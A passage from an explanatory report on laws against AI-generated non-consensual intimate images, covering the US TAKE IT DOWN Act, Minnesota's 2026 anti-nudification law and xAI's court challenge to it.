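The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US federal law, regulates distribution instead. It makes publishing non-consensual intimate images a crime, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues note that EU law sets no such deadline.

A rule on distribution applies to a fake whether it came from a filtered service, Stable Diffusion or Photoshop, so nobody can escape it by switching generators. It also doesn't restrict open development. But it takes effect only after someone has made and shared the picture, and the duty to remove the picture depends on the victim finding it. By then other people may have saved copies.

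Minnesota went further with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the penalty is $500,000 per violation. A service with good filters and many users could still owe millions of dollars if the courts counted each image that got past the filters as a violation.

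xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law restricts speech on the basis of its content and covers too much. It also said that Grok's image tool had "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, and it has begun suing users who it says evaded them. Minnesota replied that it had acted against a "staggering" amount of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok.

In September a federal judge let the state enforce the law while the case continued (MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)). He found that xAI had waited too long to seek emergency relief and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October an appeals court temporarily blocked the law. Neither court decided whether the law violates the constitutional right to free speech.
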